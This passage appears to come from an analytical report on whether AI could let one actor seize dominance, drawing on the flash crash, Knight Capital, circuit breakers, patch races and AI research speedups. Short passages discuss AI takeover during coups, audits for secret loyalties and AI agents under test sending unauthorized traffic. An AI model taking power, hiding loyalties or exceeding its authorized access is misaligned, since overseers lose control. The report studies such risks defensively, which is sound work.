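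Only the last of these depends much on being ahead of rivals, and none of them requires a sudden move. If each participant independently has a one in a thousand chance of exposing a plot, a plot that needs 10,000 people has about one chance in 22,000 of staying secret, while one that needs only 100 has a 90 percent chance. A president could reduce the number needed from 10,000 to 100 over ten years by automating one department after another. Each step would look like ordinary modernization, so rivals might see no reason to react even if they had plenty of time.

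Partial automation could weaken soldiers' check on a coup well before it removes their jobs. Armies and ministries still run on people and will for some time, but if Singh is right, plotters don't have to replace a whole army. Most coups use a small force, and the rest of the military goes along because it expects the coup to succeed. Soldiers who believe that machines will carry out an order anyway have less reason to refuse it.

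Plotters would also have to trust their AI systems. A commenter in a forum discussion of *AI-enabled coups* argues that people attempting such a coup would make it very easy for AI systems with goals of their own to take power instead, since the plotters couldn't easily use humans to keep the systems in check. This risk might deter careful plotters, but reckless ones would expose everyone else to both a coup and an AI takeover.

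AI systems might refuse as well. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar want developers and governments to adopt rules against using AI for coups and to build systems that follow them. A military AI would then refuse a plainly illegal order, as a conscientious officer should. They also propose audits for secret loyalties, strong security against tampering, and shared access to powerful capabilities among several independent groups.

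Soldiers decide somewhat independently whether to refuse an order, but copies of one AI model may all decide alike, so a single flaw or act of retraining could remove every refusal at once. One remedy, based on the nuclear rules, is to require agreement from a second party that the first can't retrain, replace or dismiss. The second party could be a different company's model or, better, a person who understands the request and has time to consider it. Someone with the power to halt an AI project could play the same role during development.

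Governments will want exceptions for emergencies. The Air Force allows crews to break the two-person rule when there is an immediate threat to people or to a weapon's security, and it specifies that war exercises don't qualify. A plotter would try to use such an exception, as Yoon did in South Korea by declaring martial law. The president could declare it alone, but a majority of the Assembly could end it.

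## Financial markets and computer networks that move faster than people

Stock exchanges and computer networks have let machines act faster than people for years. When trading software sends thousands of orders a second, another person cannot approve each one. Exchanges and networks rely heavily on responses prepared in advance, and some of those responses have failed.

### The flash crash of May 6, 2010

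On the afternoon of May 6, 2010, American stock indexes fell by 5 or 6 percent within minutes and recovered almost as quickly. The SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) reconstructed the crash in a joint report that September, *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*.

To protect its shareholdings against a fall in prices, a mutual fund company started a program at 2:32 p.m. to sell 75,000 E-Mini futures, worth about $4.1 billion. These are contracts that track the S&P 500 index of large American companies. The program was set to sell at 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. It finished in about 20 minutes, although the company had once needed more than five hours to sell the same number.

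High-frequency traders, firms whose software often holds a position for only seconds, bought some of the contracts and sold them on, largely to each other. This raised trading volume without adding any lasting buyers, and the higher volume made the program sell faster. If traders passing the same contracts around raise volume from 10,000 contracts a minute to 100,000, such a program raises its sales from 900 a minute to 9,000. In 14 seconds just before the market hit bottom, high-frequency traders traded more than 27,000 contracts but increased their combined holdings by only about 200.

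Investors who meant to hold what they bought provided much too little demand. Between 2:32 and 2:45, they bought about 50,000 contracts while similar investors sold about 80,000, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*. Both figures were at least ten times the level of the previous three days.

The E-Mini fell 3 percent in about four minutes, then another 1.7 percent in 15 seconds. At 2:45:28, the Chicago Mercantile Exchange's computers paused E-Mini trading for five seconds. They do this automatically when the next trades would set off a chain of sell orders and push the price too far at once. When trading resumed, there were fewer sellers and more buyers. The price stabilized and then rose, even though the fund company's program kept selling until 2:51.

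Calford and Oprea also stopped the clock for five seconds in their market-entry game, and in both cases the pause gave others time to respond before anything else could happen. But few people can judge a falling market in five seconds, so most of the new buy orders probably came from software or from traders who had already decided what they would pay.

Individual stocks had no such pause, and many kept falling after the E-Mini had begun to recover. Trading firms had programmed their systems to stop when prices moved too far, so that staff could check whether the data were right. Stopping was sensible for each firm, but it removed buyers all at once. Some sell orders then met only "stub quotes", placeholder bids as low as a penny that nobody expected to be used. The New York Stock Exchange slowed trading in some stocks, but other exchanges kept trading them as usual.

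After the market closed, the exchanges and the industry's self-regulator canceled more than 20,000 trades made at prices 60 percent or more away from those at 2:40. The contrast between the futures and the stocks suggests the pause helped, though one afternoon isn't enough to prove it. The futures might have been about to recover anyway, and some of the fall in stocks was a delayed response to the fall in futures.

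The exchange could stop the fall without knowing its cause, but prosecutors had to identify a culprit before they could act, which took much longer. In April 2015, American prosecutors charged Navinder Sarao, who traded from his parents' house in London, with placing huge orders he meant to cancel, including on the day of the crash. He pleaded guilty in 2016. Economists disagree about how much his orders contributed to the crash, and the official report of 2010 had not mentioned them.

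### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

Knight Capital handled about a tenth of all trading in American listed shares. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes how the firm, with nothing in place to stop the losses, lost more than $460 million on the morning of August 1, 2012.

Knight was installing new software on eight servers that sent customers' orders to the market. A technician missed one, and no second technician checked the work. The eighth server still held old code that Knight had stopped using in 2003. After the market opened at 9:30, 212 customer orders activated that code, which kept buying and selling shares because it did not detect that the orders were already filled. In about 45 minutes, Knight made 4 million trades in 154 stocks. It ended up owning about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares and owing about $3.15 billion of shares it had sold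 but didn't own.

At 8:01, an hour and a half before the market opened, one of Knight's systems began sending staff e-mails that mentioned the error. It sent 97, but nobody had designed these messages as alerts, and staff didn't generally read them. When the market opened, senior employees noticed unusual positions building up but could not quickly tell where they came from, so technicians looked for the fault while the servers kept trading. In one attempted repair, they removed the new software from the seven servers that were working correctly, which caused those servers to malfunction in the same way as the eighth.

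Knight detected the problem early but still lost at least $10 million a minute on average. It had no rule about when to disconnect a faulty system, a gap that Schwartau had also found in companies under attack. Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted shares were piling up, but it hadn't connected the limit to anything that could stop orders. If the positions grew evenly over the 45 minutes, they passed $2 million in less than a second.

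An SEC rule already required brokers to have automatic controls that block orders above preset financial limits. Compliance staff had reviewed Knight's controls and concluded that they satisfied the rule. Knight's case shows that a response set up in advance can be in place for a year before anyone discovers that it doesn't work.

### Halts, price bands and limits on orders

Exchanges and regulators have since added more automatic responses. CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010) describes a rule that the SEC approved a month after the flash crash. If a stock's price moved 10 percent within five minutes, every American exchange had to stop trading it for the next five. Rules of this type, called circuit breakers, ensure that trading doesn't continue on some exchanges after it stops on another.

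In 2013, price bands began to replace that rule. For most large companies, nobody may trade the stock at more than 5 percent above or below its average price over the previous five minutes. If the price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading stops for five minutes. Unlike a circuit breaker alone, which acts only after prices have moved, a band prevents extreme trades like those of 2010.

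Circuit breakers also cover the whole market. A fall of 7 percent in the S&P 500 stops all trading in shares for 15 minutes, a fall of 13 percent stops it for another 15, and a fall of 20 percent closes the market for the day. The 7 percent halt took effect on four days in March 2020, as investors reacted to the pandemic. The index never fell 13 percent on those days, though it closed down about 12 percent on March 16. A working group of exchanges and trading firms concluded that the halts had worked as intended, but its members had helped design the rules, and nobody knows how prices would have moved without the halts.

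Critics argue that a circuit breaker can cause the crash it is supposed to interrupt, because traders who fear being locked in rush to sell before it takes effect. Suppose a fund needs cash today and holds a share worth $94, which it expects to end the day at either $96 or $93 with equal probability. If the fund can sell at any time, it should wait, because the average of the two prices is $94.50. But if the market will close as soon as the price reaches $93, and being unable to sell would cost the fund $5, waiting is worth only $92 on average, so the fund sells at once. If many funds do this, their selling pushes the price down to $93 and closes the market.

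China is the clearest example of this "magnet effect". On January 4, 2016, its exchanges introduced rules that halted trading for 15 minutes after a 5 percent fall and closed the market for the day after a 7 percent fall. Prices reached the first limit that day and the second within minutes of reopening. On January 7, the market closed less than half an hour after opening, and the regulator suspended the rules that evening. The two limits were so close together that traders had strong reason to sell quickly once trading resumed, before the second limit closed the market. *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) uses a model to show that an approaching halt can lower prices, make them more volatile and increase the chance of reaching the limit.

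Something similar happened in the United States on October 27, 1997. The Dow Jones index took about five hours to fall 350 points, which triggered a half-hour halt. After the market reopened, the index fell another 200 points in only about 25 minutes, which ended trading for the day. Those limits were also close together, at roughly 4.5 and 7 percent, and regulators soon widened them.

Pauses in single stocks have a mixed record. *How Effective Are Trading Pauses?* (Hautsch and Horvath, 2019) compared American stocks that paused with similar ones that didn't, and found that pauses interrupted price trends and helped traders work out what a stock was worth. But prices were more volatile after a pause, and trading was more expensive. On August 24, 2015, nearly 1,300 separate pauses hit 471 stocks and funds. Some of the funds fell far below the value of the shares they owned, partly because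 traders couldn't price a fund while trading in those shares was paused.

Limits on a firm's own orders seem to work better, since they stop a mistake before anyone else has to respond. In May 2022, a Citigroup trader in London meant to sell $58 million of shares but entered an order for $444 billion. Citigroup's controls blocked $255 billion of it. The rest went to a trading program, which sold $1.4 billion before the trader canceled the order. Those sales made several European share indexes drop briefly. The trader had dismissed a pop-up list of warnings without having to read all of it, so the automatic block did more than the request for human confirmation. Blocked orders rarely make the news, so there are no good statistics on how often such limits succeed.

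Automatic responses slow markets down, but traders adapt to any they can anticipate. Someone seizing power might do the same. If a government announces that it will intervene once a company's AI reaches a certain level of ability, the company may rush past that level before officials are ready, or stop just short of it and gain strength in other ways.

### The race for milliseconds

Trading firms have also spent heavily to become faster than each other. If a permanent speed advantage leads to dominance, we might expect one of them to have won by now.

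In *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, Budish, Cramton and Shim (2015) studied this contest using two investments that both track the S&P 500, the E-Mini in Chicago and a fund called SPY in New York. When the price of one moves, the other should move too. Until it does, a fast trader can buy the cheaper one, sell the more expensive one and keep the difference, which is called arbitrage. The median arbitrage opportunity shrank from 97 milliseconds in 2005 to 7 milliseconds in 2011, while the median profit per opportunity barely changed.

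Companies spent a lot of money to save a few milliseconds. One firm spent about $300 million on a new cable between Chicago and New York that cut a signal's round trip from 16 milliseconds to 13. Competitors soon sent signals even faster using microwave towers.

The profits persisted because the firm whose order arrives first gets everything, however small its lead. Suppose a trading firm offers to sell shares at a price that has just become too low. It tries to cancel the offer before its competitors can buy. If *N* firms are equally fast, it has a one in *N* chance of succeeding, so with ten firms it loses nine times out of ten. If all ten become twice as fast, the odds stay the same. Each firm still has to invest, since any that stopped would nearly always lose. Because relative speed decides who wins, matching a competitor's speed restores the old balance at a higher cost.

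Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2022), in *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"*, measured races to trade first on the London Stock Exchange in 2015. They found more than 500 a day in a typical large company's shares. The most common winning margin was 5 to 10 millionths of a second. Six firms won over 80 percent of the races, but no single firm dominated. The races cost investors about 0.005 percent of the amount traded, or 50 pence on a £10,000 purchase.

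Ordinary investors are far slower than these firms, yet they have lost very little, because a fast trader can take only what is on offer at an outdated price. Each trade also starts afresh, since a trader can't use the shares it won in earlier races to stop other people from trading. The small stakes in the prisoner's dilemma experiments were a similar safeguard. We can't infer from markets that a large speed advantage is harmless where early gains make later ones easier, as they did for Qin.

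Budish and colleagues proposed to end the race by having exchanges collect orders for, say, a tenth of a second and then fill them all together at one price. A trader who is one millisecond faster would benefit only from news that arrives in the last millisecond before each auction, which is 1 percent of the time. The rest of the time, slower traders could correct their prices before the auction. This resembles a mandatory waiting period, but it also removes most of the reward for arriving first. Most exchanges, which earn money by selling fast connections, have not adopted the proposal.

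### Exploits and patches

Unlike traders on an exchange, attackers and defenders on the internet mostly don't compete under one set of rules, and the people who run its servers have no common authority that can make both sides stop.

When somebody finds a flaw in a widely used program, its developers write a correction, called a patch. The patch helps defenders only once they have installed it, but attackers can learn from its publication that the flaw exists and roughly where to look. Attackers then need to write a working exploit, which is software that uses the flaw to break in, and find vulnerable computers. Meanwhile, each defender has to learn about the patch, check that it won't break anything and install it.

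Durumeric and colleagues (2014), in *The Matter of Heartbleed*, measured such a race after researchers announced a flaw in the software that encrypts much of the web. The first attack they detected came less than 22 hours later. At about that time, five of the hundred most popular websites were still vulnerable, but all had patched within 48 hours of the announcement. Almost two months later, about 3 percent of the encrypted sites among the top million were still vulnerable. The researchers also e-mailed operators who had not patched, choosing at random which to warn first. By the time they wrote to the second group, about 40 percent of the first had patched, compared with 27 percent of the second. The warnings clearly helped, but most operators who received one had still not patched by then.

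The intervals have changed since then, mostly in the attackers' favor. Google's security company Mandiant estimated that attackers took an average of 63 days to start using a newly patched flaw in 2018 and 2019, but five days in 2023. Those figures leave out flaws that attackers used before any patch existed. Cybersecurity agencies in the United States, Britain and three allied countries reported that such flaws made up a majority of the most frequently exploited ones in 2023, up from less than half in 2022. Verizon's 2024 report on data breaches found that organizations took about 55 days to fix half of the serious flaws that attackers were known to be using.

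These measurements predate AI systems that can find and exploit flaws by themselves. In September 2026, software makers were issuing patches at record rates, but attacks had not risen comparably, according to *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026). But on November 24, *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC, 2026), reported a marked rise since September in attacks by people using AI agents.

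Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* that attackers combined software originally written for testing defenses with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. The NCSC said the attackers were exploiting familiar weaknesses and had gained no new abilities, but were working faster, more persistently and at lower cost. Good security practices still helped, while organizations that neglected them had less room for error. Faster attackers may therefore succeed only against defenders who were already behind on security.

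David Chismon, a senior NCSC official, explained in September why defenders struggle to speed up in the same way. He quoted the security researcher Halvar Flake's maxim that attackers' problems are technical, while defenders' problems are political. An attacker can let an AI agent try a thousand things and ignore the failures, but a hospital that lets an agent change its computers needs somebody to accept responsibility if the change shuts down a ward. Faster software helps people write patches sooner, but it does less to shorten the time managers take to agree to install them.

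The NCSC's advice has become much more demanding. Its Cyber Essentials certification has required organizations to install fixes for serious flaws within 14 days. On December 1, the agency published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), after two AI models solved the hardest hacking test that Britain's AI Security Institute had built. According to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026), the agency now wants organizations to patch in hours and to connect fewer of their systems to the internet. Connecting fewer systems helps even organizations that can't patch faster, because outsiders can reach less of what they run.

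### The PHP flaws of October 2026

In October 2026, defenders faced this race on most of the web at once. PHP, a programming language that runs about 70 percent of websites, had two critical flaws that could let an outsider run code on a server without logging in. Together, the flaws were called PHP2Shell.

| Date (times in UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 2024 | Researchers find several bugs, but nobody can exploit them and PHP's maintainers leave them unfixed |
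| Early August 2026 | The security company Calif finds a way to exploit PHP, using an OpenAI model |
| October 17 | Amazon's decoy servers record an attempted attack |
| October 20 | Word of the flaws leaks; another set of decoys receives a suspicious request at 21:57 |
| October 21, 13:40 | PHP releases its patches |
| October 21, 16:21 | The same decoys record the first attempt of a second type |
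| October 23 | Another critical flaw in PHP becomes public |
| November 19 | PHP patches seven more critical flaws |

Whittaker (2026) explains in *PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over yet* that the PHP bugs had been a low priority because they seemed too hard to exploit. Ferreira (2026) reports in *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* that a small group of maintainers already knew of the problem. They could safely ignore the defect until AI made it an emergency, so they had made little use of the two years of warning.

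Calif told the maintainers privately, and a small group kept the secret for about ten weeks. The repair changed about 200 files and added more than 10,000 lines of code, according to *PHP2Shell* (Pearlman, 2026). Writing the code was only part of the delay. *PHP Moves Security Fixes Forward After Vulnerability IDs Leak* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the PHP Foundation, which supports the language's development, blames a shortage of specialists and a habit of deciding by consensus for slowing work on one flaw by months. The foundation said it would change how it makes security decisions.

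News of the flaws began to leak on October 20. Their identification numbers appeared on forums, and Calif mistakenly published a video of its exploit. The maintainers brought the release forward. EconoTimes' *PHP's Emergency Fixes Highlight Reliance on Limited Security Staff* (2026), citing the European Union's cybersecurity agency, reports that it came out at 13:40 UTC the next day. The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) urged everyone to update immediately.

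By then, the attackers had already started. Amazon's sighting on October 17, quoted in Tsai's *PHP2Shell* (2026), came four days before the patches. OffSeq's *PHP2Shell in the wild* (2026) reports a suspicious request to its decoys almost 16 hours before the release, and a different kind of attempt 2 hours and 41 minutes after it. Even a defender who installed the patch within three hours, when the British standard used to be 14 days, would have been later than some attackers.

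Some operators apparently took their websites offline rather than race to patch them. The security company Malwarebytes, which Tsai also quotes, told readers that websites in maintenance mode that day might be taking a precaution, and mentioned warnings that operators should consider taking affected services offline until they could install the patch. An operator can close a website in minutes without understanding the flaw, much as the Chicago exchange paused trading without knowing who was selling. This works only for organizations that can close for a while, which a hospital or a power company often can't.

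*PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) reports that mass activity began soon after the release. But the expected wave of break-ins did not follow. Nine days later, Whittaker wrote that the defenders had largely averted it, and SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* reported much the same. Whittaker credits the private warning, which let the largest hosting companies install fixes before the public release, and luck, since the flaws were difficult to exploit.

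The defenders' most valuable advantage was probably that friendly researchers found the exploit first. The defenders took about ten weeks to respond, and a criminal group that had found it in August could have used those weeks to attack. The next flaw became public on October 23, and operators were still waiting for the official patch nearly four weeks later, according to Arghire's *PHP Readies Critical Security Updates to Patch Another RCE Flaw* (2026). Hurrying out a patch can also leave part of the problem in place. The November 19 update had to complete one of October's repairs, as Arghire notes in *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities* (2026).

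### AI agents under test

AI developers have to watch systems that work faster than their staff can read. According to *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke et al., 2026), OpenAI engineers saw some unauthorized traffic from AI agents under test in May 2026, but did not understand its wider significance until an audit in July.

Suppose a company could stop its agents within 35 seconds of an order to halt. Even if OpenAI's engineers saw the traffic on the last day of May and understood it on the first day of July, they took more than 70,000 times as long to understand it. Halting the agents in one second would have made almost no difference to the total delay. Most of the delay was in recognizing a reason to act, as it was for Israeli intelligence in 1973.

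A 35-second delay between ordering a halt and the halt taking effect can still matter. At its average pace, Knight Capital accumulated about $86 million of unwanted positions in 35 seconds. Even with that delay, a halt ordered at the start would have kept its loss to around $6 million. To order a halt that early, a company has to decide beforehand which signs justify stopping and accept that some stops will turn out to be unnecessary.

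### Who can stop everyone

Rosenbacke and colleagues recommend exchange halts as a model for AI because people set them while calm, so nobody has to decide in a panic. An exchange can impose a halt because it owns the place where trading happens. It can stop every trader at the same moment, including those who are winning, and cancel trades afterward. Traders accept this as a condition of taking part, and the exchange has the backing of a regulator that can fine them.

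No one has that authority over states. The 42 days' notice required by the Vienna Document can't stop an army that moves on the first day. Nobody can cancel a conquest afterward the way an exchange can cancel trades, and reversing one can take a war, as it did in Kuwait. States can prepare responses in advance, as they did with nuclear missiles on submarines, but each state controls only its own response and can't use it to pause the other side.

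A government can order every AI company in its territory to stop, so a contest among those companies could have something like a market's circuit breaker. The government would need to know when to use it and would have to remain stronger than the companies. It could not stop companies abroad. Rosenbacke and colleagues point out that each company can slow only its own work, and that the same is true of countries.

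The internet resembles international politics more than a financial exchange does, because thousands of operators have to protect themselves separately and many do so late. But most attackers want money or information, so they need the network to keep running, just as high-frequency traders need other people to keep trading. An actor that wanted to rule its rivals rather than profit from them would have no comparable reason to leave them able to recover.

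## How much faster AI lets an organization act

Trading software reacts thousands of times faster than a person, but it only buys and sells. An organization trying to dominate its rivals also has to design things, win people over, obtain permits and move equipment. AI may speed up the organization's thinking enormously and its projects a great deal, but the effects on the outside world may arrive only a little sooner, and rivals mostly need to worry about when those effects arrive.

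### Words per second

Language models write in tokens, pieces of text that average about three-quarters of an English word. In July 2026, Artificial Analysis' *Comparison of AI Models across Intelligence, Performance, and Price* ranked Mercury 2 as the fastest model, at 939 tokens a second. That is about 42,000 words a minute, or 280 times the speed of ordinary speech.

Mercury 2 was not among the most capable models, which tend to write more slowly and at much greater length. Claude Fable 5.2, from the AI company Anthropic, led the same organization's intelligence ranking in November. But *Fable 5.2 tops the benchmark but runs at batch speed* (O'Shei, 2026) reports that it averaged 45 minutes per task and took more than four minutes to produce its first token. At Anthropic's prices, the average task's $26.54 cost would buy at most about 660,000 tokens, or roughly 250 a second over those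 45 minutes. That is still more than 70 times the speed of speech, but in an emergency a person would often answer first.

Word count is also a poor measure of how much thinking a model has done, since a model may write thousands of words to reach a conclusion that an expert reaches immediately. But companies can run many copies at once. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* estimated in 2025 that the number of AI workers the world's chips could support was growing about 25-fold a year, because available computing power was growing 2.5-fold and efficiency tenfold. More copies increase what Miles calls throughput, which shortens a project only if the copies can divide the work.

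### Two long proofs

Mathematicians have recently given AI agents some work that is easy to divide among them. In August 2026, dozens of copies of Claude wrote the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. Andrew Wiles had published a proof in 1995, and the agents were rewriting a known argument in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step, including the obvious ones that human authors skip. Anthropic notes that people had expected this to take years. The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* reports that Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London had a £1 million grant to do it over five years, which is about 166 times as long as the agents took.

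That ratio somewhat overstates the agents' speed advantage. Buzzard's grant also pays for work the agents did not do, such as contributing basic number theory to Mathlib, the shared library of Lean mathematics, and writing a guide for human readers. The agents built on Mathlib and adapted 106 files from Buzzard's project and one other, according to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean*. Earlier attempts had failed when the agents lost track of the project and stopped cooperating effectively. The agents succeeded after researchers gave them a platform that mapped the dependencies between theorems. Even allowing generously for all this, they were probably tens of times faster than people.

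Parallel work accounts for much of the gain. The agents wrote about six billion tokens in 11 days, or 6,300 a second, nearly seven times what Mercury 2 could have produced alone. They also underestimated their own pace. On the fifth morning, they estimated in their shared plan that the rest of a major step would take one to three weeks, and they finished it that evening. A rival outside such a project would probably estimate its lock-in time no more accurately.

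The company Axiom Math worked on a longer proof, that of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of a large class of symmetries. About 100 mathematicians wrote the original proof, roughly 15,000 pages in all. According to Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026), the company's staff directed dozens of AI agents that produced a computer-checked version in 24 days.

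韩 (2026), in *AI写下近百万行代码，挑战核验规模庞大的数学证明工程*, compares Axiom's work with an earlier computer-checked proof of the Feit–Thompson theorem, which is only one part of the classification. That proof took fifteen people six years. Axiom's agents formalized the whole classification in 24 days, about a ninetieth of the time. This is a fairer comparison than the decades mathematicians spent on the original, because they had to find the proof. But the agents had better tools, more existing code to build on, and plenty of human help. The project page by Cureton, Ilin and colleagues, *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, credits 31 people and includes an initial plan that they gave the agents. The 24 days may not include the time spent preparing that plan.

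A Chinese team using AI had finished Feit–Thompson and three related theorems in about seven months. In early September, one of its members said that a complete check of the classification was still very far off. Axiom published a complete check less than eight weeks later.

Proofs in Lean suit AI agents unusually well because the computer checks each step quickly and reliably, nobody outside the project has to agree to anything, and the work splits into thousands of small statements. Some software projects are similar. Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes how 16 agents wrote a 100,000-line program that translates other programs into machine code. It took two weeks, according to Ars Technica's *Sixteen Claude AI agents working together created a new C compiler* (2026), but nobody timed a human team on the same job. When Anthropic had groups of agents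 build a large computer game, it found coordination much harder because the parts of the game kept affecting each other.

Agents also do worse when success is a matter of judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, asked models to design new tests, and its researchers found none of them useful. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on real tasks from the research organization Epoch AI, and none met Epoch's standard for employees.

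Finishing a project doesn't mean anyone will use the result. The Fermat proof is more than five times as long as all of Mathlib, but none of it can currently enter the library. Mathlib does not accept reviews by AI, and its human reviewers already have about 3,000 proposed changes waiting.

### Trials with programmers and a study of one laboratory

Randomized trials measure AI's effect on ordinary work more carefully, but the best-known ones used tools that are now old. In a 2023 trial by Sida Peng and colleagues, programmers with an AI assistant wrote a small web server in 56 percent less time, making them about 2.3 times as fast. Kevin Zheyuan Cui and colleagues studied almost 5,000 developers at three companies and found that access to an assistant increased the number of tasks they completed by about 26 percent. In METR's 2025 trial, 16 experienced developers worked on 246 tasks in projects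 they knew well. They took 19 percent longer with AI, although they believed it had made them about 20 percent faster.

These figures are surely too low for today's agents. But they suggest that AI's speed gains on short, self-contained tasks are smaller in complicated jobs, and that people's estimates of their own speed are unreliable. METR has had trouble repeating its trial because many developers no longer want to work without AI.

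METR spent 11 weeks studying a whole research organization, Anthropic, though not through a randomized trial. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), METR found that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how one analyzes the tests, and falls to 1.4 when the data include other companies' models. METR tentatively attributes about 80 percent of the acceleration to AI assistance.

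Readers have to take much of this on trust, because in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist offers another explanation for the acceleration in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (a thread begun in 2024). OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, when it started training them to reason at length, and Anthropic may have had the same jump a year later. If METR is right, Anthropic has only about doubled its overall pace, even though its agents did years of proof-writing in 11 days. Its research may have sped up by more than that, since each new improvement could be harder to find than the one before.

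### The faster fall in pretraining loss

A much larger figure comes from OpenAI. AI companies first train a language model to predict text, a stage called pretraining. Loss, or log-perplexity, measures how badly the model predicts. It is the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, published the losses of the company's models on a sample of its own code.

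*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), an analysis for METR, fitted two straight lines to the loss data. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, which is 7.1 times as fast. Perplexity, which is *e* raised to the power of the loss, fell by about 2 percent a year in the first period and about 14 percent a year in the second.

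The slow baseline inflates the ratio, so it doesn't mean that OpenAI now works seven times faster. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that loss barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, although OpenAI's models improved greatly through later stages of training. Loss leaves out those stages, including reinforcement learning, in which a model practices tasks and learns from the results. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, considers loss an excellent research tool but sees drawbacks in using it to set limits on AI.

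The sudden drop may also have ordinary causes. In *gw's Shortform* (2026), the forum user gw argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of human research and spare computing power all at once. Broader measures of OpenAI's models show no matching break. METR's tentative explanation for the mismatch, reported in Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), is that models differ in how much they gain from writing longer answers. The data are good evidence that one part of AI development has sped up, but they don't show how much faster AI makes OpenAI, let alone organizations that do other kinds of work.

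### Amdahl's law for a whole organization

Amdahl's law, which Miles used to explain why hiring doesn't make companies react faster, also explains how agents can be a hundred times faster at a task while the organization around them only doubles its pace. If *f* is the share of a project's time that AI accelerates, and *s* is how many times faster that share becomes, the total speed-up is

1/((1 − *f*) + *f*/*s*).

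Suppose a project takes 100 days, 60 of them spent thinking and 40 spent waiting for things that faster thinking can't speed up. If the thinking becomes ten times faster, it takes 6 days and the whole project takes 46, a speed-up of about 2.2 times. Even if the thinking took no time, the project would take 40 days, a speed-up of 2.5 times.

| Share of time that AI accelerates | Thinking 10 times faster | Thinking 100 times faster | Unlimited speed |
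|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2.2 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 80% | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 95% | 6.9 | 16.8 | 20 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50.3 | 100 |

Faster models make little difference in the top row and a large difference in the bottom row. People who disagree about how fast AI could make an organization therefore mostly disagree about *f*. Because *f* measures time rather than effort, a signature that takes a minute to write but a month to obtain counts as a month.

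### Reasons to expect a low share

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that inventing a method, turning it into products and getting people to use them happen at different speeds. Factory owners gained little from electricity when they just replaced a central steam engine with an electric motor. The large gains came decades later, after they had rearranged their buildings and retrained their workers. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread slowly too, especially where mistakes are dangerous, because organizations have to learn from real use how it fails.

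The economists Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones made a related argument about tasks that depend on each other in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2017). They argued that growth may depend less on what an economy does well than on what is essential but hard to improve. As AI makes some tasks almost free, the remaining ones take up a larger share of the time and money.

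Many of those remaining tasks would hinder a bid for dominance. A drug trial that follows patients for two years still takes at least that long. A company that designs a data center in an afternoon still has to find a site, connect it to the grid and wait for transformers from a factory with a backlog. It may also need a permit, a bank loan and a neighbor's land, and the permit office, the bank or the neighbor can delay or refuse.

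### Ways around the slow steps

An organization may also be able to shorten the 40 days of waiting in the example. Suppose they consist of four ten-day experiments, run one after another because researchers use each result to decide what to try next. If AI can plan well enough to make two of them unnecessary, the project takes 6 + 20 = 26 days and the speed-up rises from 2.2 to 3.8. An organization with enough equipment might run all four at once and finish in 16 days, more than six times faster than before. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made a similar argument in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). He accepted that slow experiments and human institutions would hold AI back at first but expected it to find ways around them. Even so, he predicted only a roughly tenfold acceleration in biology.

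Forethought also estimates about a tenfold speedup, or a century of technological progress in a decade. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* expects faster gains in mathematics and computer science, where researchers can get far by reasoning or simulation, than in particle physics or drug development. It expects people to keep making decisions at their usual speed, and compares this to living through a century of normal technological change while everyone is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

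Slow human decisions are less reassuring than they seem, because they always delay the rivals' response but delay an actor only where its plan requires them. For example, a company that needs no permits could benefit from a government that is slow to act on its competitors' complaints.

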